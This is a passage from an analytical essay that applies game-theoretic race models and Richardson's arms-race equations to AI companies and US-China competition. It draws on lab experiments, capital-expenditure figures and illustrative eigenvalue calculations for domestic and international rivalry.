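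Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before. The accord could still reduce the danger by making labs work harder on safety. If every lab raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The labs would give up part of the added safety to go faster, raising capability research from 50% to 75%. If they followed a common rule on speed, the same safety effort would lower the probability to 4%.

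This is a fair criticism of an agreement that doesn't mention speed. But the model leaves out auditors, whose reports could affect speed indirectly. A board that received a bad report might hold back an AI model, and a lab that expected this might move more carefully from the start. Whether that happens will depend on how independent the auditors are and who sees their findings, which the accord doesn't require the companies to publish.

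### Two firms that can answer each other

In the models described so far, developers choose once and stick to their choice. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any moment and find that the firms may slow down without any rule requiring it. Fudenberg and Koh wrote after Amodei and other AI executives had called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI so that safety research can catch up.

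In this model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms can develop AI. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, a disaster can end both firms' profits at any time, and the danger grows the further that firm moves beyond it. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

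Together, the two firms must weigh faster growth against survival. Suppose their profits would grow 20% a year if both raced and 10% if both kept level with safety research. If getting ahead of safety research brings a constant risk of disaster, the two do better by keeping level once that risk exceeds 10% a year. But a firm that races alone also gains at its rival's expense, so an agreement that would benefit both doesn't always hold.

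In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing is the only equilibrium when the danger is low. When the danger is intermediate, the firms may either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Only the more advanced system creates danger in this model, so a firm that is ahead can reduce the danger by stopping until its rival or safety research catches up.

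A third firm would probably make this harder. Stopping helps only until the next firm catches up, and the lead over the runner-up tends to shrink as competitors join. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the average lead is a third of the range of capability with two teams and a quarter with three. Each firm would also have more rivals to watch. Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can then build a larger lead before anyone responds.

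Openness has opposite effects in the two models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know each other's capabilities take more risks, because each team makes only one decision and knowing that a rival is close can only tempt it to cut corners. In the other model, firms meet repeatedly and can respond to what they see a rival do, so openness makes it easier for them to hold back. Since real labs release new AI models every few months and can watch each other's releases, the assumption of repeated interaction seems closer to the truth, at least for capabilities that labs don't keep secret.

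### Waiting and giving up

Competition can also make a developer slower. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms deploy AI that may turn out to be unsafe. A first-mover advantage leads firms to deploy too early, but a firm may instead wait while its rivals experiment, so that it can learn from their failures without bearing the losses. As a result, too few firms may enter the market.

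More competitors could make a firm more tempted to wait for a rival to deploy first. If a firm thinks each rival has an independent 30% chance of deploying early, the chance that at least one will do so is 30% with one rival and 76% with four. But Choi and colleagues also find that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike. Waiting is therefore a weak safeguard in an industry where most labs build similar systems.

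Developers may also give up when the prize is out of reach. Fudenberg and Koh trace this idea to models of patent races from the 1980s, in which firms that fall behind become discouraged. In Gan's formula for the contest, a lab that is far behind likewise gains less from speeding up. Arriving a month earlier adds 1.7 percentage points to a lab's chance of the prize when three labs are level, but only 0.5 points when the lab is two years behind two level rivals. The labs that matter are then those with a realistic chance of winning, and a dozen distant followers may add little pressure on the leaders.

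### Races in the laboratory

Human players who fall behind don't necessarily give up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race in pairs. Each round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward by 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them by 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player in front won a prize but could suffer a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

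The results didn't support the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just done so. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter.

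The evidence for this second effect is weaker than the title suggests. The effect is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it isn't significant in an analysis that leaves out the player's first move. It also disappears after a round in which the player chose Unsafe.

The rules of the game could explain this even if players had no fear of falling behind. Only players who won or tied for first place could suffer the setback, which took away everything they had earned. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prize was 100 points and that choosing Unsafe paid 1.4 points more per round than choosing Safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, one more Unsafe choice reduced a sure winner's expected prize by about 10 points. A player who was certain to lose risked nothing, so choosing Unsafe from behind was the better move. An AI disaster, by contrast,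 would also harm the labs that came second.

Pham and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models and extended it to groups of three, four and five. Each model played a company and chose without seeing the others' choices for that round. In the larger groups, the companies shared a fixed benefit each round, so if all chose Safe, each earned 1 point in a group of two but lost 0.2 points in a group of five. In every group size, each company earned 1 point more per round if all chose Unsafe than if all chose Safe.

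The overall rate of Unsafe choices didn't rise or fall steadily with the number of players, and patterns differed between models. Whether the leading or the trailing company took more risks depended on the model and on the personality the prompt gave it.

Armstrong and colleagues' reasoning implies that larger groups should have taken more risks, since each company was less likely to win and so to face the setback. The results don't support that prediction, but they are weak evidence against it, because a model can respond to a lower chance of winning only if it can estimate that chance. Models that could recite the rules often lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated the expected payoffs, and some changed their choices when the researchers did the arithmetic for them.

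## Applying the multi-nation equations to AI powers and companies

In Richardson's equations, six AI companies split between two countries are closer to a runaway race than two national programmes would be, if each company reacts to its rivals at home as well as abroad. This assumes that the burden of AI investment slows further investment, as the burden of arms spending does. If computing capacity instead earns enough to pay for its own expansion, the fatigue coefficient is negative, and investment grows without limit even with a single company.

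### From arms to computing capacity

| Richardson's term | Meaning for AI companies and states |
|---|---|
| Arms (x) | Computing capacity, or yearly investment in it |
| Reaction coefficient (k) | Investment prompted by a rival's |
| Fatigue coefficient (α) | The limits set by money, chips and electricity |
| Grievance (g) | Investment that would happen whatever rivals did |

Arms are the easiest of these to measure. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks the capital expenditure of four American companies, meaning their spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. These are the figures in billions of dollars:

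| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Change on a year earlier | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | +118% | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 51.4 | +114% | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 34.9 | +80% | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | about 45 | about +30% | 140 or more | 170 |
| All four | over 210 | +84% | 640 or more | 720–740 |

(Microsoft's quarterly figures are what the other three leave of the total, and its January plan is Fitzgerald's estimate.)

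Capital expenditure is only a rough measure of arms. About $51 billion of Amazon's spending went to its cloud division, AWS, and the rest to its other businesses. Spending figures also don't account for the falling cost of computing. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, suggests that hardware may double its performance per dollar every 12 to 16 months. A company with a flat budget would then buy more computing capacity every year, so spending in a race could level off while capacity kept growing.

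In the leading pattern of a runaway race, all the parties grow at the same rate, but these four companies' growth ranged from roughly 30% to 118%. If growth of 84% a year were that pattern, the dominant eigenvalue would be about 0.6 per year.

It is much harder to tell whether the companies are reacting to each other. All four raised their spending plans for 2026 between January and July, but they could have done so either in response to each other or because customers wanted more computing from all of them. Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, reports strong cloud growth at both companies. Studies of military spending face the same difficulty, because a common shock can raise rivals' budgets even when they are not reacting to each other.

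Some AI investment is probably a response to rivals. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) calls cloud companies' spending partly defensive, since a company that doesn't invest may lose customers and partnerships with AI labs. Yet *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that Apple had no comparable jump in investment when Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft sharply increased theirs from 2023. Apple's reaction coefficient seems close to zero, although Apple competes with some of these companies in other markets.

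A company can also react without spending more. In late 2025 OpenAI declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini 3 model beat its rivals on several benchmarks. According to Invezz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, paused new ventures to concentrate on ChatGPT. This reaction to Google moved effort between projects, so it would not show in OpenAI's total budget.

The grievance term is the investment that customer demand would justify even without rivals. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, defended the company's plans by predicting that AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence in Amazon's or Google's results. Executives have good reason to talk about customers when they address investors, so this evidence doesn't rule out other motives.

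*The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) describes the companies as being in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because falling behind could destroy a company while overinvesting only costs money. Taken literally, this would make the investment a grievance in Richardson's equations, since each company would spend the same whatever its rivals did. But a company that is certain to invest heavily may still consider its rivals' spending when it decides how much to invest.

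### No measured reaction coefficients

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of Richardson's reaction coefficients for AI companies or for states competing over AI. A few models contain something similar. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's security is its own AI capability minus its rival's multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient", ψ. The paper assumes that ψ is positive but doesn't estimate it. In this formula, one more unit of capability adds the same amount to a country's security whether its rival has a little or a lot, so even a large ψ doesn't imply a reaction in Richardson's sense.

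*AI Sovereignty* (2026) includes a diagram of how rival nations' AI power could feed back on each other, but gives no coefficients. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses equations of Richardson's type, with a boundary between containment and runaway, but they model attackers and defenders of the financial system rather than AI developers.

Some studies test for reactions in other data. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) ran Granger causality tests on the shares of AI research papers from the United States, China, the European Union and India. Of the twelve possible links, only those from the United States to China and from the EU to the United States were significant at the 5% level. If there were no links and the tests were independent, two or more tests would still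 appear significant about 12% of the time. Shares are also awkward data for such tests, since one country's share can't rise unless another's falls.

An experiment would give better evidence, because it can separate a rival's influence from a common shock. Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2026) asked 3,300 firms in twelve EU countries how many similar firms had invested in AI, then told a random half the true figures. Firms had substantially underestimated their competitors' investment, and those that learned the truth revised their expectations. These firms mostly use AI rather than develop it, so the results can't be used to estimate coefficients for OpenAI or Google. But researchers could adapt the method if developers were willing to take part.

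The best data on rivalry between AI developers concern their revenue. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between AI models. A leading model lost half of its share of revenue within twelve weeks and 96% within a year. Rivals' newer models took about four-fifths of the lost share. AI developers therefore have a strong reason to respond to each other, though the study doesn't estimate how much more they spend when a rival spends more.

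The release dates hint that Anthropic may time its releases in response to rivals. Its typical leading model came out one week after a rival's. Rivals released 22 such models in roughly 116 weeks, so the typical gap would have been three or four weeks if Anthropic had chosen its dates at random. This comparison rests on only eight Anthropic releases. A company can also time a release this way only if it has already built the model, so the short gap is little evidence about investment.

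A company's reaction to its rivals may not be linear either. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a company that moves slightly ahead of two equal rivals raises its market share from 27% to 46%, while one that falls behind by the same amount drops to 14%. The leader then keeps investing and the laggard almost stops, whereas in Richardson's equations the laggard would respond more strongly the more its rivals had. A related finding from British companies is that rivals spend most when they are level, and both ease off when one pulls clearly ahead. AI World's *The real cost of AI* (2026) applies this finding to the United States and China. If it holds there, a single reaction coefficient would overstate the response to a distant leader and understate it in a close race.

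### When computing capacity pays for itself

The main difference between an arms race and an AI race is that a data centre can earn money that its owner spends on another one. A government that builds a battleship has less money for the next, because battleships earn nothing. This difference directly affects the fatigue coefficient.

Let x be a company's computing capacity, valued in dollars. Each year a fraction d of it wears out or becomes obsolete. Each dollar of capacity earns m dollars after running costs, and the company invests f dollars in new capacity for every dollar it earns. Leaving out rivals and grievance,

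dx/dt = fmx − dx

so the fatigue coefficient is

α = d − fm

When fm is larger than d, the company's fatigue α is negative. A race is stable only if every nation in it has positive fatigue, so one such company makes the whole race run away, however few rivals it has.

Large cloud companies report server lives of five to six years, which correspond to a d of about 0.3 in Zhang and colleagues' conversion. With f at 0.8, fatigue would turn negative once each dollar of capacity earned more than about 38 cents a year. A company that borrows can have an f above 1. If f were 1.5, the threshold would be 20 cents.

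This calculation assumes that new capacity earns as much as old capacity. Suppose instead that the whole industry earns a fixed amount R a year after running costs. Companies can still take revenue from each other, but their total capacity X follows dX/dt = fR − dX and settles at fR/d. If R is $300 billion, f is 0.8 and d is 0.3, total capacity settles at $800 billion. Revenue can drive runaway growth only if the market grows along with capacity.

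The market has grown very fast so far. Zhang and colleagues cite figures that imply revenue is growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and more than fourfold at Anthropic. Johnston (2026), in *Why the AI capex cycle may just be beginning*, points to strong returns on invested capital at the large cloud companies and expects the expansion to continue. Jassy told investors, "We can fund this plan."

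Cash figures are less reassuring. The four companies had $62 billion of free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) in the year to September, 70% less than a year earlier. For Amazon, Google and Meta it was negative in the third quarter, so they invested more than all their businesses brought in. Much of that cash came from advertising and shopping, not AI. Profits from these older businesses can pay for a lot of computing capacity, but adding capacity doesn't increase them, so in the equations they act as grievance rather than negative fatigue.

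*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* offers a simple test of whether the spending pays for itself. Yearly AI revenue has to cover the capital expenditure divided by its useful life, plus running costs, plus the cost of capital. If we take $730 billion for 2026, a life of six years and a 10% cost of capital, this single year's investment needs about $195 billion a year in revenue before any running costs. With a life of three years it needs about $316 billion. (Buildings last longer than servers, which lowers both figures somewhat.)

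Whether AI labs earn enough to cover the loss in value of the models they have built depends on how fast the models are assumed to lose value. Zhang and colleagues calculate that in 2025 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic earned enough, after the cost of running its models, to cover this loss. With the much slower rates that official statistics use for software, both had a surplus. OpenAI's shortfall also disappears if the calculation excludes the cost of serving users who don't pay.

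Some of the revenue comes from cloud companies' own investments. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how a cloud company invests in an AI lab, which then spends the money on that company's computers. The cloud company records the payment as revenue, and the lab's higher spending helps to justify a higher valuation in the next round. An analyst who counted this money as customer demand would estimate m too high and fatigue too low.

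Amodei has explained why a lab can't ignore these limits. In an interview quoted in *AI Capex Arms Race*, he said that nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy if it bought enough computing to support a trillion dollars of revenue and earned only $800 billion. A government can usually survive overspending on its navy by a similar share, but for a company like Anthropic, fatigue may be weak for years and then suddenly become overwhelming.

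That could happen to many companies at once. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), models firms competing for a few dominant positions. It estimates that they invest around 1.5 times the efficient amount, and about three times the efficient amount in markets where demand responds less to price. Larger booms end in deeper busts, and borrowing and circular investments spread one firm's failure to others. The BIS warned in its annual report of "a protracted investment bust" if returns disappoint, as quoted in Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026). A race that the equations describe as runaway could therefore end in a crash instead of at a balance point.

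Zhang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that the race involves too little investment. They estimate that what a developer gains at its rivals' expense is only about three-quarters of the benefit that customers get without paying for it. The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues study the value of better AI models and leave out debt and busts, while the BIS paper studies the capital that companies commit. Neither counts the disaster risk that models such as Gan's address.

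### Limits that money cannot remove quickly

Ferguson lists nine constraints on the race, including the number of advanced chip factories and the lithography machines that equip them, the electricity supply, a pool of only a few hundred elite engineers, and public opposition. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 data centre projects worth $156 billion in 2025. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, not because it wanted less capacity.

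When companies compete for the same scarce chips, one company's purchases make expansion harder for all of them. Suppose each unit of capacity that anyone holds slows every company's investment by c. This adds c to each fatigue coefficient and subtracts c from each reaction coefficient. For n identical companies that all react to each other, the growth rate of total capacity becomes

(n − 1)k − α − nc

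Each additional company now adds k − c instead of k. If scarcity is stronger than rivalry (c > k), more companies make the race calmer, because they mostly bid up the price of the same chips. This effect weakens as suppliers build factories, and it may delay growth more than prevent it. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. Such contracts encourage suppliers to expand and make it harder for Google to cut back if revenue disappoints.

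### Two countries with three companies each

We can now compare a race between two countries with a race among their companies. The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from data. Each country has three identical companies with a fatigue coefficient of 1. Every company reacts to each of its three foreign rivals at 0.1 and to each of its two domestic rivals at h. If X and Y are the two countries' total capacities, measured from the balance point, then

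dX/dt = −(1 − 2h)X + 0.3Y

and Y has the same equation with X and Y exchanged. Domestic rivalry works like a reduction in the country's fatigue. With h = 0.3, a country of three competing companies behaves like a single party with a fatigue coefficient of only 0.4. The dominant eigenvalue is 2h + 0.3 − 1.

If each country merges its companies into one national programme, the domestic reactions disappear and only the reaction of 0.3 across the border remains:

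| Arrangement | Dominant eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Three companies in each country, h = 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Three companies in each country, h = 0.4 | +0.1 |
| One national programme against three companies with h = 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Two national programmes | −0.7 |

At h = 0.4, the companies in each country would settle if the other country didn't exist, with a growth rate of −0.2. Adding the foreign rivalry causes a runaway race, but domestic rivalry contributes more to the eigenvalue: 0.8, compared with 0.3 from foreign rivalry.

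Levels also differ greatly when both arrangements are stable. If each company has a grievance of 1 and h is 0.3, each company settles at 10 units, or 30 for each country. Two national programmes, each with the combined grievance of 3, would each settle at about 4.3 units.

The comparison assumes that each company's reaction to domestic rivals adds to its reaction to foreign ones. If each company instead split a fixed total reaction of 0.3 among all five rivals, the eigenvalue would be −0.7 with or without a merger. The comparison also depends on the fatigue coefficient. If revenue lowered it from 1 to 0.8 for every company, the race with h = 0.3 would run away too, with an eigenvalue of +0.1. If it were −0.1, even the two national programmes would run away, with an eigenvalue of +0.4.

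### If a national programme alarms the other side

A national programme could frighten a foreign government more than three companies that also compete with each other would. But if both countries merge their companies, the reaction would have to rise from 0.3 to above 1 before the race grew without limit.

If only one country merges its companies, reactions can grow much less before the race becomes unstable. Suppose the United States forms a national programme while China keeps three companies with h = 0.4. The race is stable as long as the product of the two sides' reactions to each other's totals is below 0.2. If only the Chinese companies become more fearful, their combined reaction can rise from 0.3 to about 0.67. If both sides' reactions rise together, each can rise only by half, to about 0.45.

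A merger may also change the budget. A taxpayer-funded programme doesn't have to earn a profit, and a government that sees AI as a matter of survival may accept almost any cost. If both programmes' fatigue coefficients fell from 1 to below 0.3, the race would escalate without limit even with no increase in fear.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a state project to build superintelligence would probably lead adversaries to threaten or attempt military action to stop it. The equations leave out this danger, so countries might go to war over a race even if their investment levels were stable.

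### Followers, allies and shared chips

The two-country example assumes both sides react equally strongly, but China doesn't seem to match American spending. Brookings compares Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years with the $650 billion that the four large American companies planned for 2026 alone. Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026* puts ByteDance's 2026 budget at about $23 billion and notes that Tencent's quarterly spending fell in late 2025. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* describes China investing more narrowly, in manufacturing and consumer products, partly to avoid a bubble.

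Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls the Chinese approach "fast follow". On this account, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production and accepts weaker models in the meantime. If Chinese companies didn't react to American capacity at all, there would be no feedback loop between the two countries, and stability would depend on each country's domestic rivalry. In the example with h = 0.4, the eigenvalue would fall from +0.1 to −0.2.

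Low Chinese spending may reflect a lack of chips as much as a lack of interest. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that American export controls raised the cost of AI development in China, and that Chinese developers responded by building models that need less computing. The controls depend on American allies. The AI Futures Project notes that the best chips come from the Taiwanese company TSMC, which relies on equipment from the United States and its allies.

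In the equations, export controls raise China's fatigue coefficient. If the Chinese companies' coefficient rises from 1 to 1.3 in the example with h = 0.4, the race becomes barely stable, with an eigenvalue of about −0.01. But if the controls also make those companies react about 11% more strongly to American capacity, that gain disappears. China's effort to build its own chip industry suggests that this response is likely, and if that effort succeeded, it would eventually remove the extra fatigue too.

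Most other countries are followers. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025) counts the European Union's €20 billion plan for AI "gigafactories" as part of a global race. The four American companies now spend that much in about ten days. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, argues that no country outside the United States and China can realistically control every stage of AI production, so the others must choose whom to depend on. Allies that can rely on American models may also spend less on AI themselves, as NATO allies do on arms.

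A follower can't destabilize a race if nobody reacts to it. Middle powers may be followers of this kind, but others do react to developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Between 2024 and 2026, the capability gap between the best open-weight model and the best model of any kind roughly halved. Zhang and colleagues estimate that if every company with closed models stopped improving, each would still lose about 41% of its market share in a year to open-weight and other minor models. If the gap narrowed by the same amount again, the loss would rise to about 66%. So a company that leads all its direct rivals may keep investing because a follower with a much smaller budget is catching up.

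Leaders in turn make it easier for rivals to follow them. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, note that OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later, because o1 had shown that the approach worked. Developers can also train a model on another model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges in distillation campaigns by three Chinese companies. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) finds that inventors in the two countries continue to build on each other's work, though unequally. Richardson's equations have no term for this effect, in which one side's arms make it easier for a rival to build its own.

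### Is "race" the right word?

According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), researchers who compare AI with nuclear weapons tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. They accept that countries could have an arms race in military uses of AI.

Arbel and Tokson object to calling AI competition a race because, they argue, it has no finish line. Knowledge leaks so quickly that a leader who accelerates may speed up its competitors too, and customers can switch products too easily for the first company to keep its market. Even self-improving AI would give a lasting lead only if its progress were exponential, and they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent that.

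Späth partly agrees, arguing that most countries have no reason to race because open-weight models give them strategically useful AI within months. But Späth thinks the United States and China are competing to be first. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) also calls AI "fundamentally a two-country race". Ferguson sees two races, one between the superpowers and one among perhaps five companies, both restrained only by finance and physical supply.

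The objection that AI development has no finish line applies to models in which one developer wins a prize, but not to Richardson's equations, which require only that each party invests more because its rivals do. His arms races had no finish line either. That knowledge leaks between rivals is a more serious problem for the equations, because a country could gain from a rival's investment as well as fear it.

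Arbel and Tokson also worry that talk of a race can create one. Each country's investment looks aggressive to the other, whose response then seems to confirm the threat. The American government's AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", called for removing barriers to AI development. In Richardson's terms, fear of China led Washington to lower its own companies' fatigue, which can destabilize a race just as a larger reaction coefficient can. The White House accord sets no limit to offset the lower fatigue.

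Ferguson accepts the word "race" and draws a similar practical conclusion. He calls for a détente between the United States and China based on AI arms control, which he expects would also ease the pressure on American companies. In the example with h = 0.4, ending all reactions across the border would stop the runaway, but it would leave the companies' rivalry at home unchanged, and the eigenvalue would be only −0.2.
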